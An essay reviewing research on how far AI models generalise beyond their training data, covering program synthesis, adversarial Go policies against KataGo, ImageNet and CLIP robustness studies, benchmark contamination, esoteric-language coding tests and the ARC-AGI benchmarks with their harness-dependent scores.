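In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured how new each case was, whereas leaving out one kind of case only classifies cases as new or not. They listed about 7 million short arithmetic programs, such as sin(x) + x, each with one input and at most six operations. Their models received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that produced them. Two programs could be close in behaviour, if their graphs had similar shapes, or in syntax, if their code had a similar structure.

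The researchers compared different ways of choosing a million training programs. A model whose training programs were spread evenly over behaviours solved 30.5% of new problems chosen the same way, but only about 10% of problems from the other two test sets. A model whose training programs were diverse in both behaviour and syntax solved about 19% of problems in all three test sets, so it did worse on the first test set but nearly twice as well on the other two.

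They also trained models on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of each space and tested them on the outer 20%. The models solved 13.1% of problems in both regions when the programs were split by behaviour, but when they were split by syntax, success fell from 18.8% in the inner region to 13.0% in the outer one, a relative drop of about 30%. Larger models did better, but each equal gain required multiplying the computation by a constant factor, and the gap for unfamiliar syntax remained. So the models could use familiar code structures to produce new behaviour, but were worse at writing code with new structures.

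All these success rates are low, partly because they count a single attempt. When allowed ten attempts, the diverse model produced at least one correct program for 47% of the problems in its own test set. A system could find a correct one by running each program on the 1,000 pairs it had received. The models were also small and wrote no intermediate reasoning.

Voigt and colleagues go further and suggest that high scores on ordinary coding tests often reflect how closely the problems resemble examples in a huge training set. This is plausible, but they did not test any model trained on that much data, and low scores from small models on a tiny artificial language can't establish it.

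### Gaps in a superhuman Go program

Gaps in coverage can occur even when data are plentiful. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, learned a single task with fixed rules by playing huge numbers of games against itself. It plays far better than any human but is still unreliable, so dense data and a narrow domain are not enough to make a system reliable.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary could only make legal moves, but during training it could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Its training used less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet it played badly in general and lost to human amateurs.

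The adversary won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo then failed to protect. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games. Human experts learned the trick and used it themselves, and it also worked on other superhuman Go programs.

KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the updated program defended well against the original adversary but not against new ones. One new adversary used a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games against a version from May 2024 that examined 65,536 positions per move. Another used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against a slightly older version that searched fewer positions per move.

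Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which the attacker and the defender took turns training against each other. The final defender beat nearly every earlier attacker, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely meet the positions that would expose its mistakes.

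In the letter-string and route experiments, a few added examples fixed the particular failure that the researchers tested. In Go, added examples fixed the known attack but not its close variants, which human players find no harder to defend against. One difference is that the attacker in Go keeps searching for the weaknesses that remain. The ring is so rare in ordinary games that it hardly affects KataGo's average performance, but an opponent who knows about it can set it up in every game, which makes C very large in the earlier bound for a change in frequencies.

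### From small models to frontier systems

The successes in these experiments carry over to frontier models, the most capable current systems, more easily than the failures do. A single network that learns a general method from a finite set of tasks shows that training can produce one, but a failure may depend on what the training left out. Several of the failures here involved something that had never varied in training, such as the leading digits of a number, the length of a string or the operation that follows a rotation. Frontier models learn from text in which all of these vary, so they may not fail in the same cases.

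Researchers who study small models often argue that their results should hold for large ones. *It Ain't That Bad* cites earlier work in which larger models were no better at longer problems, and suggests that models of all sizes may share a mechanism. But making a model larger while keeping its training narrow does not test this well, because if two rules fit the data equally well, the extra size gives no information about which one is right.

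*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) offers a better comparison because it gave the same planning task to small transformers and large pretrained language models. The models had to plan without writing down any steps. Larger models could consider more alternatives at each step, but even frontier models could plan only slightly further ahead. Long chains of steps therefore seem to remain difficult even for large models when they have to do everything internally.

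Frontier models usually write out their reasoning, and a harness can let them run programs and check the results. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) cites research in which external tools significantly improved models' performance on problems longer than those in training. An experiment that forbids such help measures what the network can do alone, which may be much less than the whole system can do.

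The Go results are harder to attribute to small models, since KataGo was already superhuman. They make it unlikely that high average ability alone will remove exploitable gaps. Language models are pretrained on text from a great many people, which provides much of the variety that KataGo's self-play lacked. But post-training relies heavily on a model's own attempts at tasks that developers have chosen, so situations that the developers didn't anticipate and the model's attempts didn't reach could still be missing.

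## Familiar tests with changed inputs

Researchers can also change the test while leaving a finished model unchanged. If a change that should not affect the correct answer alters the model's answer, the model must rely partly on surface details. Anyone with access to a model can run such a test. But a test that differs from the original may still closely resemble undisclosed training data.

### A second test set for ImageNet

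For most of the 2010s, researchers measured progress in image recognition with ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For years, they improved their scores on the same test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedure to collect 10,000 new test images. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the original ones, with the best model falling from 83% to 72%.

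Chance can't explain this, because with 10,000 images it shifts a score by only about one point. A more worrying possibility was that developers had spent years choosing whatever scored best on the old test images, and so had tuned their models to those particular images. The newest models should then have lost the most. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their accuracy in per cent closely followed a straight line:

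new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%. A gain of ten points on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of about eleven on the new one.

The remaining explanation was a difference between the images. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their candidate images, scores returned almost to their original level, so small choices in selecting images had large effects.

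Part of the drop was also a statistical artefact. To match the difficulty of the old images, the researchers used the share of workers who agreed that a photograph showed the object on its label. This share is a noisy measure when few workers judge each photograph. If eight out of ten workers accept a photograph from a mostly poor pool, that score is probably too high by chance, and a larger group would accept the photograph less often. The same score for a photograph from a better pool is probably accurate. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

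People handled the new images better than models did. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people to label the photographs. On the 590 object classes, people beat the best model by 4 percentage points on the old images and by 11 on the new ones. The models therefore did have a weakness, but a much smaller one than the first figure suggested.

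### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same straight line elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. They first rescaled each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The relation was then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b,

where a and b depend on the pair of tests. For 219 ImageNet models, this line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the new images. Similar lines appeared for satellite images from later years and, less exactly, for photographs of wild animals from cameras in new places.

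The type of model mattered little. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, nearest-neighbour methods, which just look up the most similar training examples, lay on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, or on more examples from the same distribution, moved a model up the line but not above it.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. Models that did better on familiar images reliably did better on changed ones, which would be odd if the networks had only memorised their examples. The theoretical bound on error under a new distribution allowed almost any outcome. But deep networks had no special advantage under these shifts, and the usual ways of improving a model did not give them one.

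However, this linear relation broke down when Miller and colleagues added certain kinds of random noise to images, and when they tested models on tissue slides from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals were between about 50% (chance) and 95% accurate on the new slides. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified conditions that can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the inputs have many irrelevant features. A model can then use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, which causes errors when the data shift.

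### Why CLIP loses less

More accurate models usually do better on shifted tests too, so a high score on such a test may only reflect high accuracy in general. Researchers therefore measure how far a model f lies above the line:

effective robustness = new accuracy of f − β(old accuracy of f),

where β gives the new accuracy that the line predicts for ordinary ImageNet models.

CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the internet, was the first to score well above the line on many tests. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picking the best match, so it has no fixed list of classes and needs no ImageNet training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, measured its accuracy on seven shifted tests, which included sketches, video frames and objects in odd positions.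 CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on these tests by up to 75%.

OpenAI's researchers also used ImageNet's training images to fit a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, a gain equal to about three years of progress in the field at the time. But average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly.

On the rebuilt ImageNet test, CLIP lost about 6 points, while most ImageNet models lost 12. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. The possible causes were the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of captions at test time, and the training objective.

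To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both lay on roughly the same line, far below CLIP. They then tried the reverse, removing most of the language from training on a more varied set of 15 million Flickr photographs. They trained a network first on the images alone, and then on class labels that a program had found by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a model trained like CLIP on the full captions.

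So captions made little difference except as a convenient way to collect varied images. Quantity could not be the cause either, because more images from the same distribution only move a model along the line. Further experiments ruled out the training objective and the captions used at test time, so the remaining explanation was the variety of the training images.

But variety might help because it makes a network learn more general features, as it did in Li and Webb's small models, or simply because the training data already contained images like those in the tests. Fang and colleagues' experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

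### Removing copies and removing styles

The training data of OpenAI's CLIP are not public, but researchers can train similar models on LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, confirmed that such a model is more accurate on test images that resemble its training images. It classified black-and-white sketches correctly about 35% of the time when the collection held nothing very similar to the sketch, and up to 69% of the time when the collection held a copy.

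They then added ImageNet's training images to a deduplicated version of the collection, for a total of about 201 million images. They deleted the 8.3 million images that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did. A model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% before the deletion. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches to the test therefore explained only about 5 points of the roughly 36-point advantage.

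But deleting the dog sketches most like those in the test left plenty of sketches of other things. For a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 images from the collection by hand and used most of them to train programs that separate natural photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They applied these programs to a training set from the first study, from which close matches to six tests had been removed. At least 6.4% of the images, or 12 million, were still renditions. The corresponding figure for ImageNet's training set was 0.4%.

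The researchers next built a training set of 57 million images, all natural photographs. A CLIP model trained on it did noticeably worse on renditions. They concluded that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

"Illusion" seems too strong, given the researchers' own first study. A model that has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, but no similar sketch of a dog, has to combine a familiar object with a familiar style. CLIP seems to do this often, since it did well on sketches unlike any single image in its training data. When the researchers removed the style altogether in the second study, familiarity with the objects alone helped much less, though the model still generalised somewhat from each kind of image to the other. Together the two results support the coverage version of the sceptical claim, if coverage means objects and styles rather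 than whole pictures.

The original CLIP was similarly weak at reading handwriting. It could read printed text in images, which was common in its training data, but it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than a very simple statistical method applied to the raw pixels. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data and found almost no images that looked like MNIST digits.

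These experiments used CLIP models that university groups could afford to retrain. Outsiders can't repeat them on a commercial model from 2026 without its training images. Larger training sets presumably leave out fewer styles, which would raise scores on all these tests without making a model better at styles missing from its training set.

### Word problems with harmless changes

For text, a researcher can change a problem's details without changing the reasoning needed to solve it. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, did this with a puzzle about a girl called Alice, who has brothers and sisters. The task is to find how many sisters each of her brothers has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister. Changing the numbers of brothers and sisters can change the answer without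 making the puzzle harder.

Accuracy varied strongly from one version to another, whereas a model that reliably applied the right rule would do about equally well on all of them. Many models that did well on standard benchmarks scored close to zero. Nezhurina et al. also gave the models control problems of a similar form, which ruled out simple trouble with reading the sentences or numbers as the cause. Early reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, did clearly better, but their accuracy still fluctuated between versions. Apple researchers had used a similar method in 2024 for GSM-Symbolic, a test that turns school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers.

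Failures like these are strong evidence that a model's answers depend on surface form, but they are weaker evidence about later models. Success on the Alice puzzle would now be hard to interpret, because the puzzle and discussions of its answer have been online since 2024. A newer model that solves every version may have learned to reason more reliably, or it may have trained on the puzzle.

### Obscure programming languages

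*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) has 80 short, ordinary programming tasks, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A model has to solve each one in five languages designed to be awkward. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. In May 2026, GitHub, the main public store of code, had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, but only 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

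The best models solved all 80 tasks in Python. For the obscure languages, the prompt included documentation, and in some set-ups the models could also see the result of running their program and try again, up to five times. The best score in any of these languages was 11.2%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose programs run in two dimensions across a grid. No model solved any task in Whitespace, and none solved a task above the easiest of the four levels in any of the obscure languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid programs, though many of them did the wrong thing. In the three rarest languages, 70–100% of its attempts were not valid programs.

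This looked like strong support for the view that models can't go beyond their training data. A few months later, however, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same tasks to coding agents in four of the five languages. Each agent could now keep files from one task to the next and run its programs as often as it liked before submitting an answer, with three submissions per task. The percentages of tasks solved were:

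| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

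GPT-5.4 had gone from almost complete failure to almost complete success without any further training. It and Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves. They tested the results and reused the working parts for later tasks. For one task, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters, which passed every test.

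Nobody had suggested this method to the agents. When the researchers banned it, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck tasks, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. GPT-5.4's score of 36% was still far above its best Brainfuck score of about 6% in the first study, so the rest of the set-up also helped a great deal.

A written description of the method made almost no difference to weaker agents, but ready-made helper code helped some of them. With that code, Sonnet went from solving 12 Brainfuck tasks to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, while Haiku only went from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently lacked the skill to build the tools themselves.

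The agents turned an unfamiliar task into Python programming, which their training covers thoroughly. A human programmer would probably do the same, and reducing a new problem to familiar ones is a large part of what people mean by generalising. A stronger objection to calling this generalisation is that programs that translate other languages into Brainfuck already exist online, so the method itself may not have been new to the models. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the tasks lie outside the training distribution, because they can't inspect it. The second study does establish that the low scores in the first were not a limit on what the model could do with ordinary tools.

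Physicists use FORM, a programming language that is rare online, for very long algebraic calculations. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that without documentation, none of the models tested wrote any valid programs on two of its three sets of tasks. On the third set, which depends less on FORM's peculiarities, the best model, GLM-5.3, completed 46.9%. But a programmer who had never seen a FORM manual would also write no valid programs, so the zero scores mainly reflect missing knowledge and don't show whether the models could learn the language from its manual.

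### When the test is in the training data

Contamination makes a familiar test look easier than it is. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions, and would get a share a of the others right, its score is

c + (1 − c)a.

If a model has memorised the answers to 25% of a test and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 70%, so memorisation adds 10 points. If it has memorised only 2%, memorisation adds less than one point. When OpenAI's researchers searched CLIP's training data for images from 35 tests, they found a median overlap of 2.2%, and removing the overlapping images rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. Exact copies were therefore a minor problem for CLIP compared with the presence of whole image styles in its training data.

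Familiar tests are a more serious problem in programming. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model must change a project's code so that it passes the project's own tests. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code, so a model's training data may include the solutions.

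OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this test in February 2026. Landgrebe and Smith describe the audit behind the decision. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, some problems were graded by tests that rejected working solutions. The audit also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

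Flawed problems lower the score of a model that solves them honestly, while memorised solutions raise it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on one public ranking had reached 97% by September 2026, which means 15 failures out of 500 problems. If the ranking used the original problems, the top system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have memorised solutions or been good at guessing what unclear problems required, and some of the flaws may not have made a problem unsolvable.

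As further evidence of contamination, Landgrebe and Smith point to SWE-bench Pro, a later test using code that is not publicly available. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. But Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to contamination. They go on to attribute faults in AI-written software to an inability to cope with novel situations. The audit does not support that claim, because contamination makes a score poor evidence of an ability without showing that the model lacks it.

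Fresh questions give a better idea of how much contamination inflates scores. Sharma and Chopra cite a study that tested models on new problems written in the style of GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths questions. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones, so their old scores were noticeably inflated, but most of their ability carried over. New questions rule out memorised answers, but a model may still have trained on thousands of very similar questions, so even a clean test can be close to the training data. Methods for detecting contamination from the outside are also unreliable. According to Landgrebe and Smith, a review of 55 studies found no method that worked consistently across different types of contamination and kinds of access to the model.

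### Whether shifted tests agree with one another

If some models were generally better at handling changed inputs, success on one shifted test would predict success on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked this using the task of determining whether one sentence follows from another. They gave two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, a little further training on one set of sentence pairs, then tested them on seven other sets.

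After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT model classified 96% of new sentence pairs from SNLI correctly and 86% of those from a related dataset, MNLI. It scored 49.7%, no better than chance, on PAWS, where the two sentences share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The largest OLMo2 model scored 70% on PAWS but only 61% on a set of science questions, where OPT scored 77%, so neither model was more robust overall.

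Comparing raw scores can mislead, because a model that has learned the original task better tends to do better on every version. The researchers therefore measured each model repeatedly during training. For every shifted test d, they predicted the score at time t from the score on the original task and calculated the remainder:

e(d, t) = actual score on d − score predicted from the original task.

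The remainders for different tests didn't consistently rise and fall together, as they should have if models had a general ability to handle change. Two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the pattern was no clearer in larger models than in smaller ones.

This is compatible with accuracy on the line. Skill at the original task accounts for much of the agreement between shifted tests, and Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in what was left after they removed its influence. But the remainders come from short training runs with at most 128 examples, so random variation could have hidden a weak common factor. The study also covers only one type of task and no model above 32 billion parameters.

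Results for image models are similar. CLIP is more robust than standard ImageNet models to natural shifts, such as new photographers, viewpoints and artistic styles, but *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found it generally no more robust to the other kinds of change in the paper's benchmark. Calling a model "robust" is therefore incomplete without naming the change, and anyone who plans to use the model under new conditions needs to test it under those conditions.

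## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

Each problem in the ARC-AGI tests is a new task, rather than a familiar one with different details. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 with his paper on measuring intelligence, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, has since added two more.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

Chollet considered skill at a task a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can prepare a system for any task they know about. KataGo's strength at Go, for example, gives little idea of how quickly it could learn a different game. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. Such a test gives every test-taker the same few examples and sets tasks that need only what he calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist.

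Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. A hidden rule, different for every task, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by making every object fall to the bottom. The test-taker gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Grids have at most 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

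Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that the best scores stayed around 34% between 2020 and early 2024, even though developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Progress came from systems that adapt to each puzzle as they solve it. One method, test-time training, adjusts a network's parameters using the puzzle's own examples, and a team that used it won the 2024 contest with 53.5%. Another method lets a model reason at length. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at $20,000 per task.

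ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but used several rules in each puzzle. In one, the test-taker must cut out a framed part of the grid, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. At least two people solved each puzzle, but a released version of o3 that scored 53% on the first test scored only 3% on the second. Its ability did not extend to more complicated combinations of the same kind of rule. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

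Training on similar puzzles may explain part of that rise. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, Chollet and colleagues noticed that its reasoning used ARC-AGI's number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the correct ones. Once a model has trained on millions of these, a new private puzzle may contain little that is unfamiliar to it.

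A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require broad ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC puzzles. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. It scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

### A game without instructions

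ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can choose from at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Models receive the message "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", along with directions on how to reply. They have to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

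The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games whose designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. The designers also compared the games with one another. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This measure of novelty doesn't depend on any model's score, but it can't establish how new a game is relative to a model's training data.

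Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and reserves the last 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of a public game called ls20. The player carries a symbol around a map and must change it to match a target, then reach the goal. On level 2, this means rotating the symbol and getting to the goal before running out of energy. Refuelling stations help, but each works only once, so a player who counts on reusing one may get stranded. Level 3 has a marker that changes the symbol's colour. By level 5, the marker that rotates the symbol moves, so the player has to plan where to meet it.

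The first level of each game is deliberately easy, because it takes the place of instructions. Someone pressing buttons at random would win the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

### Scoring by actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, so it measures how much experience of the game it took to learn and win. Only actions within the game count, and a model can think for as long as it likes between them. If people typically need h actions for a level and the model needs a, its score for that level is

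S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Unfinished levels score zero, and extra speed on other levels cannot make up for them.

Suppose a game has six levels, so that the weights add up to 21. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. If it takes twice as many actions as people on those levels, it scores 7%. The testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as people on a level. A model that finishes only the first level, at the slowest permitted pace, scores about 0.2%, so a score close to zero can still reflect a little progress.

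ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch that "Humans score 100%", meaning that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person completes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that members of the public made 342 attempts at the 25 public games and completed the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, six of 13 finished the game ls20, and two of 14 finished the hardest.

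The human baseline h is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. It leaves out everyone who got stuck, so matching it takes better-than-average human performance. The organisers first used the second-best player's count, but switched to the median in April 2026 because one lucky run could distort the baseline. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

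Much depends on the harness, the software around the model. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write in its replies, and discards its hidden reasoning after every action. Developers' own harnesses preserve that reasoning and summarise the earlier conversation when it grows too long. These are the main results from 2026:

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Developer's harness |
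|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The standard-harness scores for October and November come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the foundation's end-of-year results. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the testers had time to try Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort, so it might have scored higher at another.

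According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels at maximum effort in OpenAI's harness. On average, it used about half as many actions as people.

Smaller models from the same months did far worse, even if they were good at the grid puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8% on the same tests in October. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in September, only slightly higher than Inkling 2 Small, but reached 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in harness may explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it. A high score on the puzzles was therefore a poor guide to whether a model could learn an unfamiliar game, perhaps because many models had trained on similar puzzles.

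### What models got wrong in May and right in September

In May, the foundation reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the most common failure as identifying what an action does without working out its role in the game. In a game called cd82, Opus identified within six steps that one action turned a container and another dipped it in paint. It never inferred that, to reproduce a pattern on the screen, it should turn the container before dipping it.

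The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout and scored zero. This is direct evidence for the sceptics' complaint, since a superficial resemblance to something in the training data led the model to make bad choices.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's mistaken theory of the game. In a game called ka59, Opus finished level 1 in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required it to push shapes into matching places, but Opus kept its theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5, by contrast, considered more ideas, sometimes including the right one, but failed to settle on any of them.

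By September, GPT-6 Astra was turning its observations into a compact notation of its own. In a game with arms that extend and retract, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three moves in order, where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of the arms. Other notes recorded what each button did, or the player's position, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything. Earlier models had made similar notes, but the testers found Astra's far more precise.

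Astra went further when a different harness let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The coding agents that wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck had done something similar.

### Why the scores rose

Memory made a large difference. For the four models in the table from September onwards, switching from the standard harness to the developer's raised scores by 17 to 48 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% in OpenAI's harness at every level of reasoning effort, including none, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness.

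This hardly seems an unfair advantage, because people remember what they have already tried. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for this test, but not harnesses built for it. ARC Prize still holds that a future AGI should be able to win using only the notes it chooses to keep, and now reports both scores.

Memory cannot explain the rise in the best score within the standard harness, from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months. A harness can also help in ways other than remembering. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write a program that predicts the result of every action. The harness checks this program against all the moves so far and uses it to search for a plan. It then carries out the plan one step at a time, and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

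With this harness, Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, compared with 58.7% with an ordinary coding harness that already let it keep notes and run code. When Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on the ten longest games, removing any one of the harness's main components cut its score from 72.9% to between 52% and 62%. Models released months before GPT-6 therefore already had much of the ability the games require, but needed a suitable harness to use it.

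However, the designers of that harness could study the public games, and harnesses sometimes work only on games like those their makers had in mind. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. Zeng and colleagues' harness is less open to this objection because it also helped on two quite different tests.

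The models could have trained on similar games. Three games had been public since July 2025 and 25 since March 2026, and a developer could have generated thousands of imitations to train on. *ARC-AGI-3* lists this as a way to inflate scores, and its makers believe that something similar happened with the first two versions. The contest results show how much a targeted approach can achieve. Tufa Labs won with 72.6%, using a system that runs offline, while most small general-purpose models scored below 6%. Midway through the year, the same team was leading with what ARC Prize describes as a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python.

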